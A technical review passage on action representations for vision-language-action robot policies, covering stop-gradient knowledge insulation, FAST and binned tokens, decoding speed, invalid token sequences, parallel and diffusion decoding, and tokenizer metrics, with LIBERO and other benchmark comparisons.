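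The stop-gradient probably isn't the reason for the fast learning, because π0-FAST, which has no action expert, learned just as quickly. The FAST tokens seem to account for most of the learning speed, and the expert can be trained alongside them without slowing learning. The expert makes the robot move faster. π0-FAST cleared the table well but took twice as long because it generates its tokens one by one.

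To test whether the choice of action tokens matters, the researchers replaced FAST with plain bins during training. The expert still controlled the robot, so the bins couldn't slow the robot down or round its movements. The robot performed better than with training on continuous actions alone, but worse than with FAST. Keeping only every fifth time step improved the results with bins. On the table-bussing robot, which runs at 20 Hz, this leaves four commands per second, each much harder to predict from its neighbours than at the full rate. Redundant tokens therefore provide a poor training signal for the backbone even when the robot never acts on them.

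In the drawer task, a single arm had to open a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar room, put three items in and close it. Knowledge insulation did better than every alternative. Many of the failures came at the first step, opening the drawer. π0-FAST moved slowly and often lacked the precision to do it. The version without a stop-gradient had trouble following the instruction and scored lower than knowledge insulation, with a p-value of 0.049 on this task and 0.083 on shirt folding. Both results favor the stop-gradient, but with ten trials and so many comparisons, they are weak evidence for its effect alone.

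The evidence from DROID is weaker still. On real tabletop tasks in an unfamiliar setting, the new model scored 0.55 ± 0.09, π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09 and π0-FAST scored 0.45 ± 0.09, based on how much of the task the robot completed. The ranges overlap, so the order could easily be due to chance.

On LIBERO, the success rates hardly differ from those of π0:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | LIBERO-90 |
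|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, pretrained on many robots | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Insulated, LIBERO data only | 96.6% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | – |
| π0-FAST | 96.4% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 60.2% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | – |

The insulated model set records on the Spatial and LIBERO-90 suites, but on the Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, it scored 8.7 points below OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT's method of predicting continuous actions in parallel came last on the real table-bussing task, so results on one of these tests must be a poor predictor of results on the other. LIBERO also uses the same instructions in training and testing, so a policy that has lost some of its ability to understand language may not score much lower.

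### How much the stop-gradient contributes

The method is based on the idea that adding randomly initialized weights damages the backbone, and one comparison supports this fairly directly. Driess and colleagues adapted Transfusion, a design from image generation, so that continuous actions passed through the backbone's own weights. The only new weights were in the small layers that convert actions to and from the model's internal vectors. This version followed instructions better at table bussing than π0, which adds 300 million randomly initialized parameters. Both models trained on continuous actions, so continuous outputs alone can't explain π0's trouble with instructions.

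Co-training on image-and-text data also helps preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The model still followed instructions well when the researchers removed the stop-gradient and kept this data, but did clearly worse when they removed both. In a test where a mobile robot had to put unfamiliar objects in an open drawer, web data again helped most, and the stop-gradient made a large difference mainly when there was no web data. The two measures seem to protect against the same damage, so a model with one may not need much of the other.

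These experiments tested whether a robot picks up the right object, not whether the backbone could still answer questions, so they measured only part of what "knowledge" suggests. π0.5 was trained on image-and-text data and still did poorly on the VLM2VLA team's question tests, so a model can evidently follow kitchen instructions well but answer visual questions badly. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following remains far from perfect, probably because the demonstrations sometimes let the model ignore the instruction.

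### When letting the gradients through works better

Driess and colleagues never tried the stop-gradient without FAST tokens, so their results can't show how the two interact. Hancock and colleagues, at NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford, tested all four combinations in November 2026. They kept the image-and-text data in every version and began training the VLM and the expert at the same time. One set of models drove a car in simulation on 827 scenes. The others, a re-implementation of π0.5 and a retrained MolmoAct2, did three simulated jobs with a robot arm, such as stacking blocks on a tray. The table gives the average progress along the route or through the task.

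| Expert's gradients | Action tokens in training | Driving | π0.5 re-implementation | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | 60.0% | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Let through | Yes | 70.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Blocked | No | 42.5% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Let through | No | 60.1% | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Blocking the gradients without action tokens gave the worst result in every column. This agrees with the condition that Driess and colleagues set, since the backbone then learns nothing about future actions from either the gradients or the tokens. Some developers still use this combination. Hancock and colleagues list two driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, that freeze or insulate the backbone and train without action tokens.

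The results in the other rows contradict Driess and colleagues. Letting the gradients through helped even when the backbone trained on tokens, and both robot-arm models did best with no tokens. For MolmoAct2, adding FAST tokens to the version that let the gradients through lowered progress by 12 points.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because all of these models had image-and-text data, which Driess and colleagues had already found makes the stop-gradient less necessary for following instructions. The amount of robot data may explain more. The insulated re-implementation of π0.5 trained mainly on DROID's 350 hours of recordings and reached 19.5%. A published π0.5 model, pretrained on more than 10,000 hours, reached 40.0% in another team's test on the same benchmark. With that much data, the backbone may learn nearly everything the expert needs from FAST tokens, whereas with 350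 hours the expert's gradients may supply something the tokens don't. Nobody has tested this by varying the amount of data.

The order of training also matters. Hancock and colleagues tried training the driving VLM alone for the first 100,000 steps, as the π0.5 team did on a larger scale. If the VLM had learned from action tokens, blocking the gradients then made almost no difference to progress (64.8% against 64.6%), though the version with unblocked gradients had a higher rate of at-fault collisions. A backbone that already encodes motion apparently gains less from the expert's gradients.

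Each condition in these experiments was trained only once, a serious weakness that the researchers acknowledge. Differences of 2 points mean little, and even 10 points could partly reflect a lucky or unlucky start. The models also never controlled a physical robot. But letting gradients flow freely helps in three model families when everything trains together, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The stop-gradient looks like a sensible precaution when image-and-text data is missing, but its value is uncertain otherwise.

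It doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) replaces the stop-gradient with

$$\mathrm{KI}(h) = \gamma h + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$$

for a backbone output $h$. The two parts always add up to $h$, so the expert's input stays the same, but only a fraction $\gamma$ of its gradient gets through. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives full insulation and setting it to 1 gives ordinary joint training. A small value at the start, when the expert's weights are random, and a larger one later would be an obvious thing to try.

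### What developers use now

Physical Intelligence has kept the method. It trained π0.6's backbone on FAST tokens and its expert on continuous actions in a single phase, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the model's successor, presented in April 2026. π0.7 has a Gemma 3 backbone with 4 billion parameters and an expert with 860 million, nearly three times the size of π0's. It generates 50 commands in five steps instead of ten, then carries out the first 15 or 25 before predicting again.

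The developers also changed how the model receives the robot's joint positions. π0.6 received them as text, but π0.7 converts them directly into vectors with a learned layer. Driess and colleagues had found that their method worked well with either format.

π0.7 can fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding on that robot. Its success rate matched that of expert human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. Ai and colleagues credit varied data and detailed prompts, which can include the desired speed and a generated picture of the next goal. They did not train a version without the stop-gradient, so π0.7 shows that the method works at this scale and leaves open whether it is needed.

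Other developers disagree more about whether the expert's gradients should update the backbone than about whether to train it on action tokens. MolmoAct2 and NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 train the backbone on action tokens and block the expert's gradients. The developers of Wall-OSS-0.5 got better control by letting the gradients through, even with action tokens and image-and-text data in the training mixture. The final model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* also lets the gradients through. *LabVLA* (2026), on a model for laboratory robots, follows the older order of π0.5 and trains the VLM on FAST tokens before attaching a continuous output, because starting from an ordinary VLM made training unstable.

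NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, also produces continuous actions with a similar network, though it connects to the VLM differently. Continuous outputs are now common enough that researchers mostly debate which objective should train the backbone.

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets customers adapt its latest models to their own robots. Customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) gives examples ranging from a wheel loader filling a dump truck to a two-armed robot deburring parts for its own assembly, but does not describe how the models represent actions. π0.7 is still the latest model the company has announced by name.

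## Decoding speed and invalid token sequences

Developers keep a continuous output on the robot partly because action tokens take a long time to generate. During a pause of three-quarters of a second, which a chatbot's user would hardly notice, a robot arm has to stand still or keep following commands based on an old image. Some token sequences also cannot be decoded into a motion, whereas a person can still read a chatbot's clumsy text.

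### Where the time goes

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, π0-FAST needs about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of motion, while π0 needs about 100. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of passes each model makes and the number of parameters used in each pass. π0-FAST typically generates 30 to 60 tokens, each requiring a pass through a language model with 2 billion parameters, while π0 takes ten steps through an action expert with 300 million. Multiplying passes by parameters gives a total 20 to 40 times larger for π0-FAST. Its measured time is only about 7.5 times longer, partly because both models first have to process the images and the instruction.

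The passes have to run one after another because each needs the token from the one before. In each pass, the graphics card reads all the weights from its memory. Two billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so one token takes at least 4 milliseconds and 60 tokens take at least 240 milliseconds. The actual time is several times longer, so better software could shorten it. Pertsch and colleagues suggest three approaches, which they left to later work. These are storing the weights in fewer bits, writing custom code for the graphics card, and using speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

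A robot that stops to compute each one-second chunk is moving 57% of the time with π0-FAST, which takes 750 milliseconds per chunk, and 91% of the time with π0, which takes 100. Pertsch and colleagues found that the pauses made testing much slower but did not hurt performance, because nothing on the table moved by itself. A cup on a conveyor belt moving at 200 millimetres per second would travel 150 millimetres during π0-FAST's pause, which is more than many grippers can open, and 20 millimetres during π0's. A policy could learn to aim ahead of the cup, but it can't tell the cup's speed from a single image.

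Liu and colleagues used an A100 processor to measure the delay for small policies that share a four-layer transformer. The table shows their results for 32-step chunks on LIBERO and how far the cup would travel during each delay.

| Output | Tokens per chunk | Delay | Cup travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bins | 224 | 517 ms | 103 mm |
| FAST | 44 on average | 114 ms | 23 mm |
| Learned tokens (OAT) | 8 | 27 ms | 5 mm |
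| Diffusion | – | 42 ms | 8 mm |

Bins and FAST both take about 2.5 milliseconds per token, so the delay depends almost entirely on sequence length. On RoboCasa, where each action has 12 numbers, the binned sequence grows to 384 tokens and the delay to 888 milliseconds, while the eight learned tokens still take 30 milliseconds. Because OAT's tokens are ordered, a policy can also stop after the first one, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

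Shrinking the network speeds up decoding less than shortening the sequence does. These policies have about 5 million parameters, 400 times fewer than π0-FAST's language model, but they generate each token only five to ten times as fast. This comparison is rough because the graphics cards differ and both measured times include image processing.

Simulators normally pause while the policy computes, so slow decoding doesn't lower a policy's success rate in simulation. The delay therefore can't explain the binned policies' low success on LIBERO, though it may well have contributed to their failures on the real arm.

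The delay grows with the number of joints. In *FASTer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used FAST on a two-armed mobile robot with 21 numbers per action. Two seconds of motion required 150 to 200 tokens, which took about three seconds to generate, so the robot would spend more time computing than moving. The delay also varied from chunk to chunk, because FAST uses more tokens for complicated motions. A control loop has to allow for the longest delay, which is likely to come during the most complicated motions.

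### Sequences that decode to no action

The varying length of FAST sequences causes a second problem. A chunk of $H$ steps with $D$ numbers each needs exactly $H \times D$ integers to fill the table of frequencies that the inverse cosine transform takes as input. Byte-pair encoding gives each token a fixed string of integers, but the strings differ in length. If token $i$ expands to $\ell_i$ integers, a sequence of $n$ tokens is valid only if

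$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = H \times D$$

Nothing in next-token prediction enforces this. The policy has to learn from examples how many integers it has already produced and when to stop.

The earlier example of two joints over four steps needs eight integers: 3, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Four tokens can encode them, representing 2, 1, 1 and 4 integers respectively. If the policy ends with the token for two zeros instead of four, it produces only six integers, and the software can't arrange them into four rows of two. In text, a similar mistake might add or drop a few spaces, but the text could still be displayed.

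*Action Decoding Errors*, a Hugging Face post by kiddyna, describes an invalid token sequence from a policy trained on LIBERO's Spatial suite with the released tokenizer. The policy generated 12 tokens for a chunk of five steps with seven numbers each. The tokens expanded to 33 integers instead of the required 35, and decoding failed. At LIBERO's 10 Hz, five steps last half a second, which is half the length the tokenizer was built for and may have made errors more likely.

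Adding zeros until the count is right seems an obvious repair. Liu and colleagues call it catastrophic, because one missing integer moves all the later ones into the wrong places. Suppose the policy leaves out the second integer in the example, and the software adds a zero at the end:

| | Integers | First joint | Second joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | moves from about 0 to 0.3 | stays at 0.1 |
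| One missing, then padded | 3, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | stays at 0.15 | stays at −0.1 |

The first joint no longer moves during the chunk, and the second goes to the wrong side of zero. If the policy had only left out zeros at the end, padding would have restored the motion exactly, but the software can't use the count to distinguish the two cases.

It isn't clear how often policies produce invalid sequences. Liu and colleagues observed that FAST failed to decode consistently on their real arm, but they gave no rate. Large policies must either avoid the problem most of the time or recover from it, since one version of π0-FAST reached 94.2% on LIBERO in the *FASTer* comparison. The small policies that scored 23.0% with FAST had far fewer parameters for learning the counting.

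Implementations handle decoding failures differently. The released FAST software returns a zero action for safety, according to *Best Practice for the FAST Tokenizer*, a set of notes by a user. Whether that is safe depends on what zero means. If the commands are changes in position, the arm roughly holds still and the policy can try again with a new image. But on FAST's normalised scale, zero is the midpoint between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so if the commands are joint targets, a zero would send every joint towards the middle of its usual range.

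*Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OAT, lists padding, truncation, rejection and constrained decoding as the options for handling invalid sequences. The small FAST policies above used rejection, so their low scores may partly reflect the decision not to repair those sequences. Constrained decoding tracks how many integers remain and blocks any token that would exceed that number. This guarantees a valid length but not the right motion. If a policy skips an integer early on, all the later ones will still be in the wrong places, and the constraint only makes the policy add the missing integer at the end.

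Bins and learned tokenizers with a fixed number of tokens avoid invalid sequences, because every possible sequence decodes to some motion. *FASTer* also reports that fixed-length sequences were much easier to train on. Success on LIBERO rose from 79.4% with FAST to 96.7% with its fixed-length tokenizer when the backbone was InternVL3.5-2B, but only from 93.5% to 94.8% with PaliGemma2. The tokenizer differs from FAST in many other ways, so fixed length may account for only part of the gain.

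### All tokens in one pass

A fixed length also makes it possible to generate the whole chunk at once. In parallel decoding, the software fills every action position with a placeholder, and the model predicts all the tokens in a single pass. Jiang and colleagues trained policies both ways with the same tokenizers. For tokens $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and an observation $o$, the loss for parallel decoding is

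$$L_{\text{parallel}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(T_i \mid o)$$

In a parallel policy, the probability of each token does not depend on the earlier ones, as it does in the usual loss. The policy therefore cannot learn to copy earlier tokens, but it also cannot match one choice to another. In the earlier example, where the left route around a cup goes up and the right route goes down, it can combine left with down.

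Parallel decoding lowered success on RoboTwin by 8 points with Jiang and colleagues' plain tokenizer, but did not lower it when the tokenizer also used the robot's joint angles. A tokenizer can therefore make up for the coordination lost in parallel decoding.

The best-known parallel system is OpenVLA-OFT, the modified OpenVLA from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. It replaces the language model's causal attention, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, with attention in both directions. The paper reports that OpenVLA-OFT produces 26 times as many actions per second as the original and raises LIBERO success from 76.5% to 97.1%. Parallel decoding is not the only cause of these gains. OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight actions at a time on LIBERO instead of one, which accounts for much of the speedup. In addition, it outputs continuous values instead of action tokens and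 receives more inputs.

### A block at a time

Block-wise decoding is a compromise in which the model generates several tokens in each pass, then uses them as context for the next group. *FASTer*, from December 2025, fits the groups to the structure of its tokenizer. For a single arm on LIBERO, the tokenizer turns 20 time steps into three residual codebook levels with seven tokens each. The policy predicts the seven coarsest tokens together, then the seven that correct them, then the final seven, so it needs three passes instead of 21.

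To switch from text to actions, the model outputs a special marker, which the software copies seven times to create the positions for the first block. A modified attention mask lets each position attend to the others in its block and to everything before the block. But positions can't attend to the tokens selected for the others in their block, because the software selects all seven tokens at the end of the pass.

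Liu and colleagues compared the total time per chunk on an RTX 5090:

| | LIBERO, single arm | Two-armed mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| FASTer | 112 ms | 237 ms |
| π0 | 176 ms | 225 ms |
| π0-FAST | 197–556 ms | 1,100–3,000 ms |

The FASTer paper claims up to a threefold reduction in latency compared with π0, but these figures show a reduction of only about 1.6 times on LIBERO and none on the mobile robot, where FASTer needs 12 passes. Its advantage over π0-FAST is much larger.

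A pass that predicted seven tokens took 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 6.4 for a single token. We would expect this small difference if most of the time goes on reading the weights, which the card does once per pass regardless of how many tokens it predicts. Decoding is also no longer the slowest step on LIBERO. Processing the images and the instruction takes 88 of the 112 milliseconds, so even instant decoding would save just over a fifth of the total.

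The faster decoding didn't reduce accuracy. In a separate test without FASTer's small action expert, block-wise decoding cut the delay from 323 to 140 milliseconds, and success on LIBERO rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.7%. Liu and colleagues argue that different action dimensions depend only weakly on one another, so predicting them together loses little.

How well a policy performs when it generates several tokens per pass depends on how the tokenizer was trained. *Ordered Action Tokens* (Liu et al.) generates 16 tokens in five passes, in blocks of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Applying this schedule to tokens designed to be generated one at a time lowered success on LIBERO from 79.7% to 66.3%. In the original tokenizer, each token could depend on all the earlier ones, so the last eight were hard to predict all at once. Retraining the tokenizer so that tokens in the same block could not depend on each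 other raised success to 80.8%, still with five passes.

The result did not carry over fully to a second backbone. Averaged over several benchmarks, the two methods tied at about 64% with PaliGemma2, but with Qwen3-VL the block-wise version scored 50.6% and the one-at-a-time version 56.8%. Block-wise decoding keeps the left-to-right order between blocks, so the model can still reuse stored computations for finished blocks. It gives up that order within each block, which may require changing the tokenizer.

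### Revising tokens already written

In all the methods so far, a token stays fixed once the model has generated it. If the first token of a chunk sends the hand to the wrong side of a cup, the model can only adapt the later tokens to that error. Discrete diffusion does not generate tokens in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues describe it as repeatedly refining all the tokens in parallel.

Discrete Diffusion VLA (Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with every action position masked. In each round, the model predicts all the masked tokens, and the software keeps the most probable ones and leaves the rest for the next round. In the cup example, the first round might fix only the side, say "left". The second round uses that choice to predict the height, so it selects "up". The policy regains the coordination that parallel decoding loses, and it can still fix many tokens in one round when they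 don't depend on each other. Decoding eight steps of seven binned numbers each takes 56 passes one token at a time, but 12 passes in 12 rounds, because each round is one pass.

Simple masked diffusion never changes a token after filling it in. Discrete Diffusion VLA can re-mask a doubtful token, such as one that would close the gripper too early, and predict it again with more context. Discrete Diffusion VLA reports a success rate of about 96% on LIBERO, close to OpenVLA-OFT's.

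DFM-VLA, from March 2026, uses discrete flow matching, which allows revision at every step. The model learns a rate $u$ at which each token should change into each other token. In a small time step $h$, the token at position $i$ becomes a different token $y$ with probability

$$P(x^i_{t+h} = y \mid x_t) = h\,u^i_t(y, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the whole sequence at time $t$. With a rate of 2 and a step of 0.1, the token has a 20% chance of changing to $y$. Because the rates depend on the whole sequence, a change in one token can lead to changes in others, including earlier ones.

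Both methods require the language model to fill gaps using tokens on both sides, although its pretraining taught it to predict each token only from the preceding ones. LLaDA-VLA avoids this mismatch by starting from a language model that already generates text by diffusion, but most VLMs aren't built on such models. Storing finished computations, which speeds up ordinary text generation, also helps less when any action token can still change. Since the number of positions is normally set before the first round, these methods suit bins and fixed-length codebooks better than FAST, whose token sequences vary in length.

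## Which action formats work best, and why comparisons disagree

A tokenizer can decode quickly, always return a valid motion and reproduce the recordings closely, yet still lead to a poor policy. Binning is the clearest example. Liu and colleagues measured almost no reconstruction error for bins, but policies that generated binned chunks did badly with a small transformer and with two VLMs of 2 and 3 billion parameters. Researchers have since proposed other measures of how learnable a format is, but these only partly predict success. They have also run large comparisons of success rates, which contradict one another.

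### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

Reconstruction error is normally an average over single actions, which hides how small errors add up. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encoded LIBERO demonstrations, decoded them and replayed the results without a policy. FAST reproduced each action to within 1 mm, but the hand drifted by about 40 mm over an episode, and only 90% of the replays completed the task. The other chunk tokenizers tested reached 80% at most.

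Their own tokenizer, ActionCodec2, limits drift by carrying rounding error forward. Suppose the hand can move only in steps of 10 mm, and a demonstration moves it 3.4 mm three times in a row. Rounding each movement separately gives zero every time, so the hand ends up 10.2 mm behind. ActionCodec2 adds the leftover error to the next movement before rounding. That gives movements of 0, 10 and 0 mm, and the hand is never more than 3.4 mm off after a step. With this method, drift stayed below 5 mm and 97% of the replays succeeded.

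Drift matters less when a policy controls the robot than in a replay, because the policy receives new camera images and can correct itself. Policies trained on the chunk tokenizers succeeded in 89 to 96% of LIBERO trials.

How a tokenizer groups motion into symbols can affect success even when the decoded motion stays the same. Dong and colleagues encoded the same rounded movements with ordinary byte-pair encoding and with a version that can merge movements of any coordinates, adjacent or not. Both decode to identical motion, but success on LIBERO was 94.3% with ordinary merging and 96.9% with the flexible version. *ActionCodec*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that adding codebooks to lower the reconstruction error raised success only from 95.2% to 95.5%.

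### What the policy has to predict

*ActionCodec*, from February 2026, starts from the training loss. Let $C$ be the tokens for an action chunk $A$, and let $o$ be the images and the instruction. With $\mathbb{H}$ for entropy, the expected cross-entropy loss of a policy $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_\theta) + \mathbb{H}(C\mid o)$$

The first term is the model's error, the gap between its probabilities and those in the data, and training can reduce it. The second is the target entropy, the uncertainty about the tokens that remains even with full knowledge of the images and the instruction. It depends on the tokenizer, so training the policy can't lower it. It splits further:

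$$\mathbb{H}(C\mid o) = \mathbb{H}(C\mid A) + I(C;A) - I(C;o)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A tokenizer that always encodes the same chunk in the same way has $\mathbb{H}(C\mid A)=0$. The middle term then equals the entropy of the tokens, and $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $S$ entries can't exceed

$$I(C;A) = \mathbb{H}(C) \le n\log_2 S$$

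bits. The ActionCodec tokenizer encodes one second of motion in 16 tokens from 2,048 entries, so its limit is 176 bits. FAST, with the same vocabulary size and an average of 24.3 tokens, has a limit of about 267 bits. A thousand bins for each of 140 numbers allow about 1,400. A smooth reach needs far fewer bits than that, and the spare capacity can record the tremor in a demonstrator's hand, which no camera image predicts.

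The team varied the number of tokens and the vocabulary size in policies built on a 256-million-parameter VLM and trained on LIBERO's Goal suite. Using more tokens made the policies more prone to overfitting, and their success rates fell late in training. Vocabulary size had a much smaller effect. With too few tokens, the tokenizer lost detail that the robot needed.

The equations are exact, but as the paper acknowledges, they don't prove that lowering any single term improves the robot. For example, a tokenizer that encoded every motion as the same token would have zero target entropy but would be useless.

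### Neighbouring chunks with the same tokens

Target entropy also grows if tiny differences in motion produce different tokens. Two 20-step chunks that start one time step apart share 19 of their actions, and the camera images at those two moments are almost identical. If the tokens nevertheless change, the policy has to learn two different answers to nearly the same question. The overlap rate measures how often this is avoided:

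$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Pr\big(c_k = c'_k\big)$$

where $c_k$ is the token at position $k$ in one chunk, and $c'_k$ is the token at the same position in the chunk that starts one time step later. If 5 of 16 tokens change from one chunk to the next, the overlap rate is 69%.

The policy predicts each chunk without the previous chunk's tokens as input, so it cannot copy them. A high overlap rate therefore does not cause the problem that redundancy causes in binned chunks.

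The team tested the idea by training three tokenizers with the same number of tokens and vocabulary size. An additional loss pulled together the codes for slightly perturbed motions, and its weight set the overlap rate. The table gives the average absolute reconstruction error and the success of the resulting policies on the Goal suite early in training.

| Overlap rate | Reconstruction error | Success after 500 steps |
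|---|---|---|
| 26% (plain learned tokenizer) | 0.020 | 8.2% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 70% | 0.028 | 33.4% |

The most accurate tokenizer gave the worst policy. Between 40% and 70% overlap, the error hardly changed while success nearly tripled. All three tokenizers used every codebook entry, so a collapsed codebook can't explain the gain. Although 500 steps is very early in a run of 30,000, the paper also reports better final policies at higher overlap.

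FAST reached only 2% after 500 steps, but this result is weak evidence about overlap because a policy needs time to learn to generate FAST sequences that can be decoded.

Overlap also doesn't correctly rank different kinds of format by success. FAST has the lowest overlap in the team's main comparison, 19%, but the second-highest success. Bins have twice FAST's overlap but far lower success. One reason may be that the measure compares tokens position by position, so one extra FAST token near the start shifts all the later ones out of alignment. Overlap is therefore a useful guide to how fast a policy learns within one family of tokenizers, but not to which family to choose.

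### How one wrong token spreads

A policy that generates tokens in sequence can also rely too heavily on its earlier tokens. ActionCodec measured this by scrambling one token while a trained policy was generating a chunk, letting the policy continue, and comparing the decoded motion with the recording. It tested three tokenizers. In the first, each token's encoder query could attend to the motion but not to the other queries. In the second, the queries could also attend to each other. In the third, each query could attend to the motion and to earlier queries, but not to later ones.

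With the separate queries, the error stayed low no matter where the scrambled token was. The error was higher with the other two, and their policies also learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The team concludes that links between tokens encourage a policy to rely on its earlier output, so one mistake leads to more.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose tokenizer, OAT, deliberately links each token to the earlier ones and performed better when its tokens were ordered. But their test of ordering kept those links, so it is quite possible that coarse-first order helps while links between tokens hurt. In comparisons by other researchers, OAT scored 7.6 points below ActionCodec on LIBERO in one and 1.3 points above it in another.

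### Keeping similar motions in order

ActionPiece, from September 2026, is based on a different measure. Lian and colleagues ask whether motions that were close together before encoding are still close together after decoding. They define the distance between two commands with positions $p$ and $p'$, rotations $R$ and $R'$, and gripper states $g$ and $g'$ as

$$\delta = \alpha_p\left\|\frac{p-p'}{s_p}\right\|^2 + \alpha_R\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{rot}}(R,R')}{s_R}\right)^2 + \alpha_g\,|g-g'|^2$$

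Here $d_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the smallest angle that turns one orientation into the other, the scales $s$ come from the training data, and the weights $\alpha$ are fixed for each robot. The distance $d$ between two chunks is the average of $\delta$ over their time steps.

Physical rank consistency then compares distances before and after tokenization. For each chunk $A_i$, the researchers find its 32 nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$ and calculate

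$$\mathrm{PRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho\Big(\big[d(A_i,A_j)\big]_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i},\ \big[d(\hat A_i,\hat A_j)\big]_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\Big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the decoded chunk and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. Suppose three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a chunk, and at 1.1, 2.6 and 2.2 after decoding. The second and third have swapped places, and the correlation is 0.5.

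To preserve the order, ActionPiece adds two losses to a tokenizer with an ordinary learned codebook. The software pairs each chunk in a training batch with one chunk that is physically near and one that is far. One loss pushes the learned features of the near pair to be closer than those of the far pair. The other does the same for the probabilities of choosing each codebook entry.

Across 55 combinations of tokenizer and benchmark, policy success correlated more closely with rank consistency (0.68) than with reconstruction accuracy (0.54). The two measures are hard to separate in the seven versions in the table, which all used the same Qwen3-VL-4B backbone. LIBERO-Plus consists of 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, with changes such as new camera angles or lighting. The policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO.

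| Tokenizer | Squared error (×10⁻⁴) | Rank consistency | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.06 | 0.902 | 90.9% | 60.4% |
| + codebook-probability loss | 3.92 | 0.916 | 92.9% | 62.4% |
| + feature loss | 3.63 | 0.947 | 93.8% | 65.4% |
| + both (ActionPiece) | 3.32 | 0.953 | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| + evenly spread features | 3.77 | 0.950 | 93.3% | 66.5% |
| + matching changes over time | 3.83 | 0.924 | 94.8% | 66.1% |
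| + attracting nearby motions | 5.09 | 0.889 | 94.3% | 63.5% |

ActionPiece has the highest rank consistency, but it also has the lowest reconstruction error. Ranking the seven versions by consistency gives a correlation of 0.86 with their order on LIBERO-Plus, and ranking them by error gives 0.79, so these results hardly favour one explanation over the other. The last version breaks both patterns because it beats the standard tokenizer on both benchmarks despite having the highest error and the lowest consistency. The ActionCodec explanation may fit this result better, since attracting nearby motions should make their tokens more alike and raise their overlap rate. However, the researchers don't report overlap rates for these versions.

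### The success rates side by side

Three comparisons put several formats on the same pretrained backbone and list average success over LIBERO's four main suites. A dash means the format wasn't tested.

| Format | *ActionCodec* | Lian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | SmolVLM2-2.2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | G0.5 |
| 1,000 bins | 53.4% | – | – |
| Decimal numbers as text | 49.6% | – | – |
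| VQ-VLA | 60.5% | – | – |
| MiniVLA's tokenizer | 82.6% | – | – |
| FAST | 90.6% | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| OAT | – | 86.1% | 91.0–96.4% |
| X-Tokenizer | – | – | 88.8% |
| BEAST | – | – | 95.5% |
| ActionCodec | 95.5% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| ActionPiece | – | 94.8% | – |
| ActionCodec2 | – | – | 96.7–98.2% |

FAST and ActionCodec have fairly stable scores across all three columns. The surprising scores come from outside this table. Goyal and colleagues got 94.7% from a model that writes its actions as text, nearly twice the score for text in this table. Shirai and colleagues got 89.5% from bins. Liu and colleagues got only 23.0% from FAST, and on their other three benchmarks FAST did worse than bins.

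### Text at 49.6% and at 94.7%

Both systems output chunks of eight time steps, and neither backbone was pretrained on robot data, so differences in chunk length or robot pretraining can't explain the gap. The backbones are also close in size, at 2.2 and 3 billion parameters.

Written formats differ in length. VLA-0's integers take about 230 tokens per chunk. ActionCodec tested raw Python lists of decimals, in the style of VLM2VLA but without its plans or LoRA training, and these took 312 tokens. Length can't be the only cause of failure, although longer output gives a policy more chances to make errors. When ActionCodec extended the chunk to 20 steps, text took 779 tokens and succeeded 20.4% of the time, while bins took 140 tokens and succeeded 3.5% of the time.

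Averaging overlapping predictions and hiding digits during training contribute little, since each added less than 3 points in Goyal and colleagues' own tests.

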